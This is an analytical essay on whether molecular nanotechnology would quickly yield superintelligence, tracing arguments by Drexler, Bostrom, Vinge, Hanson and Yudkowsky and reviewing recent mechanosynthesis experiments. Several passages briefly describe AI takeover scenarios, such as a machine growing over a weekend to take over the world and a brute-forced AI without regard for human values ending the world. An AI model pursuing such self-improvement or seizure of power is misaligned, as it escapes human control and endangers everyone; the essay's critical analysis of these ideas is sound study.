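# Would nanotechnology quickly lead to superintelligence, and would any other route?

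## The claim, its terms and the steps it depends on

Molecular nanotechnology, or molecular manufacturing, is a proposed way of making things with machines that would place atoms or molecules exactly where a design requires. Nobody has built such machines, but since the 1980s some authors have argued that they would supply enough computing power to create minds superior to human ones, and that those minds would soon produce superintelligence. Superintelligence here means minds that far exceed the most capable humans in practically every intellectual field.

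A more general claim, which does not depend on nanotechnology, is that once a mind somewhat better than any human's exists, a vastly better one would soon follow, whatever produced the first. The first might be a trained AI system, a copied brain, a human with an enhanced brain, or even an organisation that thinks better than its members do.

How plausible either claim looks depends a good deal on what "nanotechnology", "superintelligence" and "quickly" mean, and writers on the subject use all three loosely.

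### Molecular nanotechnology and the assembler

In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of the 1986 book that popularized nanotechnology, Drexler (2023) distinguishes bulk technology from molecular technology. Bulk technology, in which Drexler includes both flint tools and silicon chips, handles atoms in huge numbers without controlling them individually. Molecular technology would handle individual atoms and molecules with precision.

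The word "nanotechnology" misleads most easily when applied to computer chips. Since Drexler first wrote, chipmakers have shrunk the smallest circuit parts from micrometres to nanometres, which are a thousand times smaller. A modern processor is therefore nanotechnology if size is the only criterion. But chipmakers still lay down, expose and etch whole layers of material at a time, and they don't control where particular atoms go.

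Much laboratory work is also called nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, includes carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold into chosen shapes) and scanning tunnelling microscopes in the broad sense of the term. It distinguishes them from atomically precise manufacturing because none of them lets anyone program the manufacture of large structures. In a question-and-answer guide to transhumanism, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) describes how two IBM physicists used a probe microscope in 1989 to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. This is a borderline case because they controlled single atoms but made only a tiny pattern on a surface.

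An *assembler* would close this gap. It is a programmable molecular machine that could build a wide range of structures, including copies of itself. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar. They read a genetic message and join amino acids one at a time in the order it specifies, and the chain then folds into a protein. An assembler would also build step by step, but from a much wider range of parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, quotes Drexler's description of an assembler that looks like a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. In his description, a device behind the box reads a tape of instructions and moves the arm accordingly. Conveyors bring in energy and groups of atoms, and these groups bond to the unfinished structure on contact.

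Even a "general" assembler has limits. Drexler wrote, in a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist. Bostrom says an advanced assembler could build almost any chemically stable structure, which is still an enormous range. He adds that assemblers become cheap once they can copy themselves, and that manufacturing then becomes a software problem. A laboratory with an assembler would still need a design for a computer before it could build one, so the pace of progress depends on how fast people can produce designs and lists of instructions.

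### Superior intelligence and superintelligence

"Smarter than human" can refer to either of two thresholds. A *superior intelligence* is a mind or system that outdoes the ablest humans at most intellectual work, but only by a limited margin or only in speed. A *superintelligence* far exceeds them in practically every intellectual field, in both quality and speed.

The gap between a faster mind and a qualitatively better one may be large. In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vinge (1993) used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Bostrom makes the same distinction, also with a dog, but adds that a person who lived long enough, never made an error and had enough scrap paper could in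 principle compute anything that a computer can. Speed might therefore substitute for quality in the end, but this doesn't help predict how soon superintelligence would arrive, because the scrap-paper method could take longer than the universe has existed.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* replaces the pair with a division into three. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter guide from an online reading group on the book, summarises it:

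- A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, set the bar high: its overall performance, across many very general domains, must vastly outstrip that of any existing cognitive system.
- A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and much more intelligent in kind, as Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, define it. The usual comparison is between humans and other animals.

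The reading group's guide uses an internet search to show how working faster differs from adding people. Someone who works at ten times normal speed finds a fact ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Groups do well on work that splits into parts, but they have to spend effort on communication.

By the definitions above, Bostrom's speed superintelligence is only a superior intelligence, despite its name. His quality superintelligence is a superintelligence if its advantage covers practically every field. A collective could be either, since a million extra researchers of ordinary ability might only do more ordinary research, or might together reach results far beyond those of any existing institution.

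Bostrom also argues that each of the three could ultimately produce the others, so all have the same "indirect reach". This is nearly the claim at issue, except that "ultimately" sets no time limit.

### The chain of steps

Laid out in order, the nanotechnology argument has five steps:

1. Assemblers arrive.
2. Assemblers yield vast computing power.
3. That computing power yields a superior intelligence, either by training or by copying brains.
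4. The superior intelligence speeds up research.
5. The faster research yields superintelligence before its returns run out.

The computing power would come from *nanocomputers*, computers whose logic parts have molecular precision. Authors usually measure it in *brain-equivalents*. One brain-equivalent is the computing rate an author assumes is enough to do what one human brain does, and these assumptions differ by orders of magnitude. If assemblers delivered many brain-equivalents before anybody knew how to make a mind, there would be a *hardware overhang*, meaning more computing power already available than the new kind of mind needs. The first such mind could then run very fast, or in many copies, as soon as it worked.

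Getting from hardware to a mind is a separate problem with two proposed solutions. One is to train a system, letting it learn from data or from trial and error without modelling it on a human brain. The other is to make an *upload* (also called a whole brain emulation), a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. More computing power helps with both, but an upload also requires a detailed map of the brain and working models of its neurons, and a trained system requires a training method that works.

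A superior intelligence could speed up research by thinking faster than people do. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a brain gets through nearly three years of *subjective time*, time as the mind counts it, in each calendar day. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short answer to a magazine's annual question and not the later book, suggests that human brain power is arguably the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, more brain power speeds up nearly everything. But if experiments, construction or money set the pace, any of them can be a *bottleneck*, a part of the process that does not speed up with the rest and so limits the whole.

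The last step involves two opposing tendencies. One is *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system's improvements increase its ability to make further improvements, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s. The other concerns the *returns to research*, meaning how much progress a given increase in research effort yields as the easier discoveries run out. Self-improving researchers who face ever harder problems might speed up, hold steady or slow down, and these definitions alone do not determine which.

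The general claim starts from an existing superior intelligence, so it needs only the last two steps, that research speeds up and that it reaches superintelligence before returns run out. Vinge's routes to that starting point are computers that "wake up", large networks together with their users, close links between humans and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Three of the four depend on better computer hardware, but none depends on an assembler.

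Evidence can therefore affect the two claims differently. A proof that assemblers cannot work would refute the nanotechnology argument without affecting the general claim, whereas good evidence that research returns fall steeply would weaken both. Adding steps also makes an argument less likely to hold. If, for illustration, each step has an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the last two alone.

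But the general claim, though short, has to hold for every route. An upload that runs at a thousand times human speed might easily lead to faster research, while a slightly better-run company might hardly speed research up at all. Someone who defends the claim for trained AI still has to defend it separately for organisations.

### What "quickly" can mean

Suppose that on day 0 a laboratory has a working general assembler, raw materials, energy and a way to give the assembler instructions. It also has any designs people prepared in advance, which may be many or none. It does not yet have a nanocomputer, a program for a superior mind or a map of anyone's brain. How many days pass before a superintelligence exists?

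The example grants the first step, so the answer is a sum of three waits:

*T* = *t*(computing power) + *t*(superior intelligence) + *t*(superintelligence)

Each term is the time from the previous milestone to the one in brackets, and the longest term largely determines the total. If nanocomputers took a month and the first superior mind took another twenty years, the nanotechnology argument would be wrong about speed, even if superintelligence followed the same day. The general claim is only about the third term, the time from the first superior mind to superintelligence.

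Bostrom's 2014 book sorts that third wait, roughly speaking, into three classes. His clock starts at human-level machine intelligence, which is slightly earlier than a superior intelligence, and stops when a machine is radically superintelligent. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's guide to the chapter, the classes are:

| Bostrom's term | Time from human-level machine to superintelligence |
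|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Minutes, hours or days |
| Moderate takeoff | Months or years |
| Slow takeoff | Decades or centuries |

Applied to the whole wait from day 0, the same scales give three readings of "quickly": within hours or days, within months to a few years, or within decades (weeks fall between the first two). Decades are quick only by historical standards. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but does not exclude a slow one. The guide's writer, who doubts the argument, reconstructs it with the conclusion that the transition would take "minutes to years". A year is about half a million minutes, so someone who accepts that conclusion has still not chosen between the first two readings.

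One forecast shows why the choice of timescale matters. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* predicts that automated AI researchers could fit ten years of progress in algorithms into less than a year, and that the result would be systems vastly smarter than humans. Nobody has measured such a speed-up. If someone did measure a tenfold speed-up, and ten years of ordinary progress were enough to reach superintelligence, the wait would be about one year. That would support "months to a few years" and refute "within days", because doing ten years of work in three days requires a speed-up of about 1,200 times. It would also refute "decades", but only if superintelligence is in fact about ten years of ordinary progress away. If it were 300 years away, the same tenfold speed-up would mean a wait of thirty years.

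So a speed-up alone does not determine how long it would take to reach superintelligence. That also depends on how much progress is still needed and whether the speed-up would last until then.

The most common error in this subject is to treat "sooner than otherwise" as if it meant "within days". "Sooner than otherwise" compares two possible histories. If superintelligence would take sixty years without assemblers and forty with them, then assemblers bring it twenty years sooner, but it is still forty years away. Almost any useful research tool would bring it sooner in this sense. In *When Is "Soon"?*, the economist Robin Hanson complained of a similar looseness. He had debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who favoured scenarios in which a machine in a basement grows over a weekend until it can take over the world. The philosopher David Chalmers, apparently inspired by such scenarios, then argued only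 for vastly greater intelligence "within centuries". A century is about 18,000 times as long as a weekend. Vinge uses two timescales in one phrase when he wonders what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman mind.

In his 2003 guide, Bostrom expects automated production systems that double the stock of capital in a few hours or less. A reader can easily apply that timescale to the rest of the nanotechnology argument, but it is an estimate of how fast machines could make more machines. Bostrom says the time needed to solve the software problem of superintelligence is harder to estimate.

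## The nanotechnology argument as its authors stated it

The versions of the nanotechnology argument differ most in how they handle the software problem, which is how to get from a fast computer to a mind. In 1986 Drexler proposed avoiding it by copying the brain. Bostrom first guessed that fast hardware would let people solve it within a few years, then in September 1998 put forward an argument that doesn't require solving it. Yudkowsky supposed that somebody might overcome it with sheer computing power. These authors also measure time from different starting points, so one version's "24 hours" and another's "few years" can't be compared directly.

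### Copying a brain without a theory of thought

Drexler's chapter on AI in *Engines of Creation* begins with engineering software. He separates technical AI, which would design and test physical things, from social AI, which would deal with people and might pass for human in conversation. He expects technical AI to matter more in the race towards assemblers and thinks it may well be easier to build.

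His main example is EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford. It used rules of thumb and could generate and rate new ones. Lenat gave it two hundred pages of rules for a futuristic naval war game and a battle simulator. He let it design fleets overnight and weeded out the bad results each morning. The resulting fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, but Lenat and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Lenat credited the program with about 40 per cent of the result and himself with the rest.

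Drexler extrapolates from this to programs that would design molecular machines. Such programs would bring assemblers sooner and give engineers more designs ready to build when the first assembler worked, so the jump that followed would be bigger. Assemblers would then supply faster hardware for the same kind of program. *nanotech and ai*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, calls the prediction about design software so accurate that people now take it for granted, since nobody could design a modern complex system with pencil and paper. That supports the part of the argument about design tools. But the post also puts "real" AI about a decade off and real nanotechnology a decade after that, so on this guess the AI would not need the assembler.

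Drexler is more cautious about general AI than about design software. To program it, he says, people will need new science, and he therefore places it "beyond firm projection". His way round is to simulate the brain's neurons:

1. Molecular machines the size of viruses examine a brain cell by cell, and molecule by molecule where necessary.
2. Researchers learn from this how neurons work.
3. Engineers build devices that respond as neurons do, and connect them in the same pattern.
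4. If every part and every connection is right, the whole works as the brain did, only faster, because its parts are faster.

Drexler thinks engineers could reproduce a brain without any fundamental new insight into thought, and he says the approach "seems guaranteed to work" for that reason. This is too strong, because the approach still needs a good theory of neurons, including how synapses (the junctions between neurons) change as the brain learns. Drexler is aware of this difficulty, and allots one nanocomputer to each of the roughly one quadrillion synapses to model those changes. He calculates that the whole device would fit inside a cubic centimetre.

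He gets his speed figures by comparing the parts of a brain with electronic ones. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, and the experimental electronic switches of the time were a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Signal speed is the limit, so a brainlike electronic device should run about a million times faster than a brain. A compact device, in which signals travel shorter distances, might run more than ten million times faster if it could be cooled.

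To allow for the heat, Drexler describes a "conservative" version, a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that runs a million times faster than a brain. It draws fifteen megawatts and needs three tonnes of cooling water a minute. Every ten seconds it does as much design work as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days. The arithmetic is right, since such a year contains about 10.5 million seconds, and a millionth of that is about ten seconds.

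These calculations cover only how fast a copied brain would run once it worked. Drexler gives no figure for how long it would take to map the brain or understand neurons. He says that decisive breakthroughs in AI would be "years in arriving". Once assembler-built AI was at work, he expected many fields to reach the limits of natural law "in a brief time" and then stop, because nothing further would be possible. He doesn't say how many days or years that would take. His claim is also about technology, and a civilisation could have perfect rocket engines without having a superintelligence, although he did expect AI development to go beyond the complexity of a single human mind.

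### Whichever comes first

Twelve years later Bostrom said he believed that either superintelligence or nanotechnology would "fairly soon lead to the other", and that these were the two technologies that mattered most. He was contributing to a set of comments that Hanson had organised on Vinge's idea of the *singularity*, the creation of superhuman minds, after which progress would take forms that humans find much harder to understand.

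He said in one sentence that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. His argument that nanotechnology would lead to superintelligence takes more steps. With assemblers, people could easily build hardware more powerful than a brain. They could then upload outstanding people and run them at higher speed, or create a mind from scratch using neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units) or genetic algorithms (which breed programs by variation and selection). He thought hand-written AI was less likely to succeed.

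Bostrom's intuition was that the from-scratch methods would succeed fairly soon after the hardware became adequate, in "perhaps as little as a few years", but he said there was no way to be sure. If the software turned out to be very hard to develop, uploads might become the first superhuman minds, though only in the weak sense of running fast. If uploading also proved impossible at that stage, superintelligence would have to wait until someone solved one of the two problems.

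So "a few years" is the short end of a guess, counted from when the hardware exists. It would be wrong to quote it as Bostrom's forecast for the whole wait from day 0.

Bostrom also thought that AI could arrive before assemblers. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, based on estimates of the brain's processing power and of when computers would match it. By 2009, in his answer for Edge, he had superintelligence leading to nanotechnology instead of the reverse. An AI improves itself in ever faster cycles, reaches radical superintelligence within "weeks, hours", and then develops molecular manufacturing, among other things.

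### Why assemblers alone would not be enough

In the same comment, Bostrom considered a world with nanotechnology but no superintelligence. He expected technological progress to be very fast by the standards of 1998 but did not expect a singularity, because people would still have to design whatever the assemblers built. He thought the design problems would be huge for complex machines or medical instruments, and that several years would pass before most things were made with nanotechnology.

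Vinge agreed with the conclusion but was more pessimistic about what would happen instead. He thought tools and design problems would grow so complex that progress as a whole would level off. The two men disagree about whether a world with assemblers and only human designers would advance quickly for a while or stagnate, but both name design as the obstacle. Hanson had also named it in a 1996 mailing-list message. He granted that nanotechnology would help people make better nanotechnology, but pointed out that such feedback implies change at *some* speed, which need not be high.

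The obstacle could also block the step from computing power to a mind. Replying to another commentator, Vinge proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint" to Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip). According to this rule, the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. In symbols, with *S* for the effectiveness of the software, *H* for the power of the hardware and *k* for a constant:

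*S* = *k* log *H*

Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do. A nanocomputer a million times as powerful as its predecessor would add six of those amounts, the same as six ordinary tenfold improvements over the years. Vinge was imagining how analysts in 2050 might explain a singularity that never came. He did not claim that the rule was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of "effectiveness". He suggested watching how people build very large systems. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if they kept to deterministic software engineering, but he would expect the singularity if they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology.

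In a mailing-list discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues in September 1998 (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge said he thought a very sudden takeoff was the most probable outcome. He ranked second the outcome that no singularity happens at all, because people never learn to manage complexity.

### The nanotech-uploading argument, line by line

If design is the obstacle, one remedy is to make more designers, and faster ones. Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity*, a message of 8 September to the Extropians mailing list, called this "the nanotech-uploading argument". Its attraction is that it assumes nothing about how hard it would be to write the software for a superintelligence. The message is one paragraph long, and most of its sentences are separate premises:

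1. *A general assembler arrives in the first half of the twenty-first century.* This is an assumption, and the message contains no argument for it.
2. *With nanotechnology, people can upload humans.* This too is an assumption. On a mailing list five months earlier, Clemmensen (1998) had said that uploading would take major advances in fields like neurophysiology as well as a large increase in computing power.
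3. *Nanotechnology provides computers fast enough to run an upload at high speed.* Here there is a calculation behind the premise. Drexler had sketched a mechanical nanocomputer the size of a sugar cube with, on Bostrom's account, a million times the processing power of a human brain. The "million" also depends on the brain-equivalent chosen.
4. *After one day, each upload has lived through more than two thousand years.* This is arithmetic. A million days, divided by 365, is about 2,740 years of subjective time.
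5. *In that time the uploads "almost certainly" design better computers.* Bostrom mentions electronic nanocomputers and quantum computers. The premise is a judgement, though a fairly modest one if the uploads are able engineers.
6. *They control a molecular laboratory at molecular speeds, so they need not wait for humans to do the trial and error.* This is an assumption.
7. *Given enough raw material, they build themselves larger and faster computers, and machines that fetch more material.* Bostrom states this one as a conditional.
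8. *All this can happen in less than 24 hours.* This follows only if everything above it holds.

So one premise rests on an engineering calculation and another on dividing one number by another. The rest are assumptions or judgements. That doesn't make them false, but exact figures like "2,740 years" and "24 hours" tend to make them seem precise too.

The 24 hours begin when the uploads are already running. The message doesn't estimate how long it would take to build the first nanocomputer, scan a brain or get a simulated brain to work properly. Bostrom gives a figure for only the last of the three periods that make up the total time from day 0.

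Even after the last wait, the argument does not reach superintelligence as defined here. By the end of the day the uploads have better computers and plenty of material, but the message does not describe them becoming a different kind of mind. When Hanson told the list that Vinge had disavowed the upload argument, Vinge replied, in the exchange that Finney and colleagues conducted, that he had not written it off. He liked that it avoids most people's reasons for thinking superhuman minds impossible. But he said that its most conservative form yields only "weak superhumanity", in which the uploads would look superhuman to everyone outside without becoming much greater within themselves. To reach superintelligence, the uploads would have to discover how to improve a mind, which is the software problem the argument was meant to avoid, though they would have a great deal of time to work on it.

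At a million times normal speed, a single upload does 2,740 person-years of thinking a day, as much as 2,740 people do in a year. That many people would make a sizeable research institute, and nobody expects one of those to reinvent computing in its first year. The upload has the advantage of never having to hand its work over to anyone else, but it also has nobody to talk to. Moss (1998), who answered Bostrom on the list two days later, guessed that a lone human with unlimited time could not recreate the achievements of a human society, and asked how many uploads the argument needs. Bostrom wrote of "brains" in the plural, but at that speed each brain needs a whole sugar cube, because a cube running a thousand minds could give each of them only 2.74 years a day. With assemblers to make the cubes this may not matter much, since a thousand cubes would supply 2.74 million person-years a day.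 But the argument would then assume much more than it states, because it would need a thousand uploads who can work together for millennia and stay sane.

Moss also doubted whether brains would speed up as computers do. He suspected that chaotic processes play an important part in the brain, and that an upload might need a different kind of hardware, which might have to run at the same speed as everyone else. He offered no evidence for this, but the argument does rest on an unstated assumption that more processing power would make a brain run faster. A million times the processing power could instead run a million brains at normal speed, which wouldn't give any of them 2,740 years. To run one brain a million times faster, the hardware has to finish each moment of the simulation in a millionth of the usual time, however many processors share the work.

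The laboratory premise is also limited, because Bostrom says only that the uploads need not wait for *humans*. They would still have to wait for the laboratory, and Drexler's figures from 1986 suggest how long. He expected molecular manipulators to make a million motions per second, which is a comfortable one motion per subjective second for a mind running a million times faster than normal. But he also expected small experimental apparatus to take "only minutes" to build, and one minute would last nearly two years for such a mind. If each round of building and testing took five minutes, the uploads could fit 288 successive rounds into the day and would wait nine and a half subjective years for each result.

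Drexler thought a million experiments could easily run at once, and that designers would need fewer of them anyway, because parts with every atom in place behave more predictably than bulk metal. Both points help, but designers would still have to wait when one experiment depends on the result of the last, and it is unclear whether 288 rounds would be enough to develop a new kind of computer.

Bostrom claimed to have shown only that the singularity would happen "no later" than uploading, and allowed that it might well happen before anyone uploads a brain. Uploading therefore gives a latest date for the singularity, which is of little use for estimating how soon superintelligence would follow the assembler unless uploading itself would follow quickly. Enthusiasts disagreed about that. In a 1999 exchange titled *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, Leitl quoted and rejected John Clark's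 opinion that uploading would be "pretty straightforward" once nanotechnology existed. Leitl said it would mean either preserving a brain almost perfectly and then destroying it in the scan, or putting between a million and a billion nanomachines inside a living skull. He thought it would be much easier to breed a superhuman AI from scratch on nanocomputers. Clark did not mind which technology came first, because he thought either would start the singularity.

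### A group that needs no suppliers

In *Total Nano Domination*, a 2008 blog post from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky asked whether a small group with a head start in nanotechnology could outcompete the rest of the world.

He thinks that it might, because of the supply chain. A team that writes better software still buys its chips from a manufacturer and its electricity from a power company. It can't improve those things itself, so its gains improve only a small part of what it depends on. A group with a mature molecular factory could use the atoms around it as an endless stock of perfectly machined parts, and if the factory could make solar cells, the group would have its own energy as well. It could then use every improvement directly to make the next one. Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, had already counted such "genie nanotech" among several visions of independence that underrate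 the worldwide division of labour.

Yudkowsky listed reasons why self-sufficiency might not bring a sudden lead. Machines can make 25, 90 or 99 per cent of their own parts before they make all of them, so rival countries would probably approach full self-copying together. A group whose machines could cover the Earth in two days would still need weapons or surveillance systems to rule it, which somebody would have to design. He also thought that Drexler's technical book on molecular machinery was properly cautious except about debugging, where it assumed that a faulty part always fails at once, visibly and without side effects. Bostrom and Vinge had named this design obstacle ten years earlier.

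If the group has uploads as well as the factory, it also has its own supply of researchers. Yudkowsky imagines a world with full nanotechnology in which one team gets uploads to work properly a day before its rivals. The first uploads run at ten thousand times human speed. In the first hour they have about a subjective year, in which they raise their speed to a hundred thousand times human speed. The next hour gives them more than ten years, in which they reach a million times human speed and start work on enhancing their own intelligence.

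The argument depends on the order of invention. If working uploads came before nanocomputers, they might run at a hundredth of human speed, and Yudkowsky thought they would then give nobody a special advantage. The two-hour sprint depends on a hardware overhang, and on the first tenfold gain in speed taking the uploads a year of work and the next taking ten. Yudkowsky chose those figures for illustration and did not derive them.

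He said he did not believe the scenario. He expected instead that someone would "brute-force" an AI without any regard for human values on the new nanocomputers, and that the end of the world would follow "in short order". To brute-force an AI means to use an enormous amount of computation in place of an understanding of how minds work. The post doesn't estimate how much computation would be enough. In a comment, a reader who doubted that any realistic amount would be enough asked him for an argument. Without one, this version doesn't explain how people would get from nanocomputers to a mind, a step that the other versions fill with years of work or an upload.

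### The versions side by side

| Version | Route from assemblers to a superior mind | Time claimed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Molecular machines map a brain, and engineers rebuild it from faster parts | None for the mapping; "a brief time" from fast AI to the limits of technology | Engineers can copy neurons without a theory of thought; experiments cause little delay |
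| Bostrom, comment on Vinge, 1998 | Neural networks or genetic algorithms on nanocomputers, with uploads in reserve | "Perhaps as little as a few years" after adequate hardware | Enough hardware makes the software problem tractable |
| Bostrom, uploading argument, 1998 | The ablest people, uploaded and run a million times faster | Under 24 hours after the uploads start | Uploading works; one fast computer per mind; a laboratory that keeps up |
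| Yudkowsky, upload race, 2008 (he did not believe it) | Uploads on nanocomputers that already exist | Two hours from 10,000 to 1,000,000 times human speed | Hardware overhang; uploads can keep raising their own speed |
| Yudkowsky, brute force, 2008 | AI by sheer computation on nanocomputers | None to reach AI; disaster "in short order" afterwards | Computation can replace understanding |

None of the five gives a figure for the time from the first assembler to the first nanocomputer. The only estimate of the time from nanocomputer to mind is Bostrom's "few years", which he called an intuition. Even if the resulting mind then did everything his uploads were supposed to do in 24 hours, the total time from day 0 would still be a few years.

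## Whether molecular manufacturing will arrive, and how suddenly

In his uploading argument, Bostrom assumed that a general assembler would arrive before 2050. Whether he was right depends on whether anyone can build one, and how much difference it would make also depends on how fast it could multiply. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the other. The laboratory evidence that an assembler is possible has improved a good deal since 2025, although nobody is close to building one. There are many calculations of how fast an assembler could multiply, but hardly any evidence.

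### The calculations in *Nanosystems*

In ordinary chemistry, molecules move randomly in a liquid or gas until they collide, and chemists choose conditions that make the right collisions likely. In *mechanosynthesis*, a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot, so that a bond forms only there.

Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) worked out how well machines of this kind might perform. Heat is an obvious threat, because it makes everything at this scale shake, and a tool that shakes too much will bond to the wrong atom. For a tool held with stiffness *k* at absolute temperature *T*, the typical sideways error is

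*σ* = √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* / *k*)

where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives an error of about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so the tool would have to stray several times its typical error to reach the wrong one. This is one reason why Drexler wanted to build with diamond-like materials, which are very stiff.

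From many calculations of this sort, Drexler concluded that devices could each perform more than a million bonding operations a second, and that production systems could double their own equipment in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). Nobody had built any of these machines. Hanson, who criticises Drexler on other grounds in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, thinks little in the book is likely to be very wrong. But even if every number in it is right, the book shows only that physical law allows such machines. Building them also requires a series of steps that people can carry out with the tools they have.

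### Smalley's objections

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of football-shaped carbon molecules, thought the chemistry itself would fail. He and Drexler argued about this in public, most famously in a trade magazine for chemists in 2003. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 commentary on a website about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), goes over the dispute and sides with Drexler. Smalley had three main objections:

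- **Fat fingers.** A reaction involves many atoms around the site where the bond forms. Smalley thought a machine would have to control all of them at once, and that there was no room for so many fingers. Drexler replied that the tool would need no fingers. It would hold one reactive group by an ordinary chemical bond, and the shapes of the tool and the surface would constrain everything else.
- **Sticky fingers.** A reactive atom would bond to the tool that carried it and refuse to let go. Drexler's answer was that designers could choose the tool's geometry and chemistry so that the right bond breaks when the tool pulls away.
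- **Water.** Living cells do precise chemistry with enzymes, and enzymes need water. Smalley argued that an assembler which worked like a cell could therefore never make the many materials that are incompatible with water. Drexler said that his machines would use neither enzymes nor water, since conveyors and positioning arms would bring the parts together.

Neither man could point to an experiment that settled the matter. In 2006 the US National Research Council, in a review of the government's nanotechnology programme, declined to take a side. Its committee accepted that people could do the theoretical calculations, but said nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rate, speed or energy efficiency of molecular manufacturing systems. It recommended funding research that produced experimental demonstrations. That verdict was fair at the time, and those four criteria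 are still useful for judging later experiments.

### Silicon, diamond and hydrogen

Some experiments were already under way. In 2003, researchers in Osaka used the tip of a force microscope to pull a chosen atom out of a silicon surface at low temperature and to put a single atom into a vacancy. They used only mechanical force, with no applied voltage.

*Hydrogen lithography* is older and has proved more useful. Experimenters coat silicon with a layer of hydrogen one atom thick and knock out chosen hydrogen atoms with electrons from a scanning tunnelling microscope. Molecules from a gas then stick only to the bare spots. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* how other groups have made single-atom transistors and parts for quantum computers this way. But the gas molecules land at random angles,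 and experimenters have achieved atomic precision with only a few substances, including compounds of phosphorus and arsenic.

Drexler's designs needed diamond-like solids, and diamond turned out to be much harder to work with. From the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led a small group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, that designed tools for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. Almost all of its work was theoretical. In one simulation, a germanium-tipped tool failed to deposit the carbon in four runs out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later simulation that used a more advanced method, the germanium tool succeeded every time, and only an experiment could show which simulation was right.

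The physicist Philip Moriarty began trying this on diamond at the University of Nottingham in 2008. After ten months his team had a few blurred images of the diamond surface. On silicon, an experimenter can restore a damaged microscope tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so each time the tip lost its shape the team had to move it to a piece of metal for repair and then back. They gave up on diamond and moved to silicon, where they used a tip to work a tiny mechanical switch. By about 2013 the collaboration, whose plan had called for commercial nanofactories by 2030, had more or less stopped publishing.

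### The new molecular tools

Freitas and Merkle also helped write a series of papers from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. The papers contain the best evidence so far that mechanosynthesis works.

The company's method deals with an old weakness of the scanning tunnelling microscope. Normally a sharp metal tip scans a surface, and nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. Barrera and colleagues turned this round in what they call *inverted-mode* microscopy. The moving part is a silicon pyramid with a flat, clean top. On the surface opposite stand tall molecules of a known structure, each on three legs. Each molecule acts as a tip that takes an image of the flat top, and it can also react with it. One operation goes like this:

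1. The experimenters find a molecule that stands upright, and use a voltage to knock off the iodine atom that caps it. This exposes a highly reactive end.
2. They line up the reactive end with a chosen atom on the flat top and set the voltage to zero.
3. They bring the two together and pull them apart again, going 50 picometres (about a third of the distance between carbon atoms in diamond) deeper each time, until something changes.
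4. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to take an image of the result.

In the first test, at 4.4 kelvin (about −269 °C), a molecule removed the chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues then added atoms (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). They removed two hydrogen atoms from the surface and put a pair of carbon atoms in their place. They repeated this to draw an X out of eighteen carbon atoms. They also joined two pairs to make a chain of four. Blue, Morin and colleagues worked on bare silicon, where placing carbon succeeded only about half the time (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026). They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon atoms instead.

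| Operation | Surface | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
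| Extend the other pair as well | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | Bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
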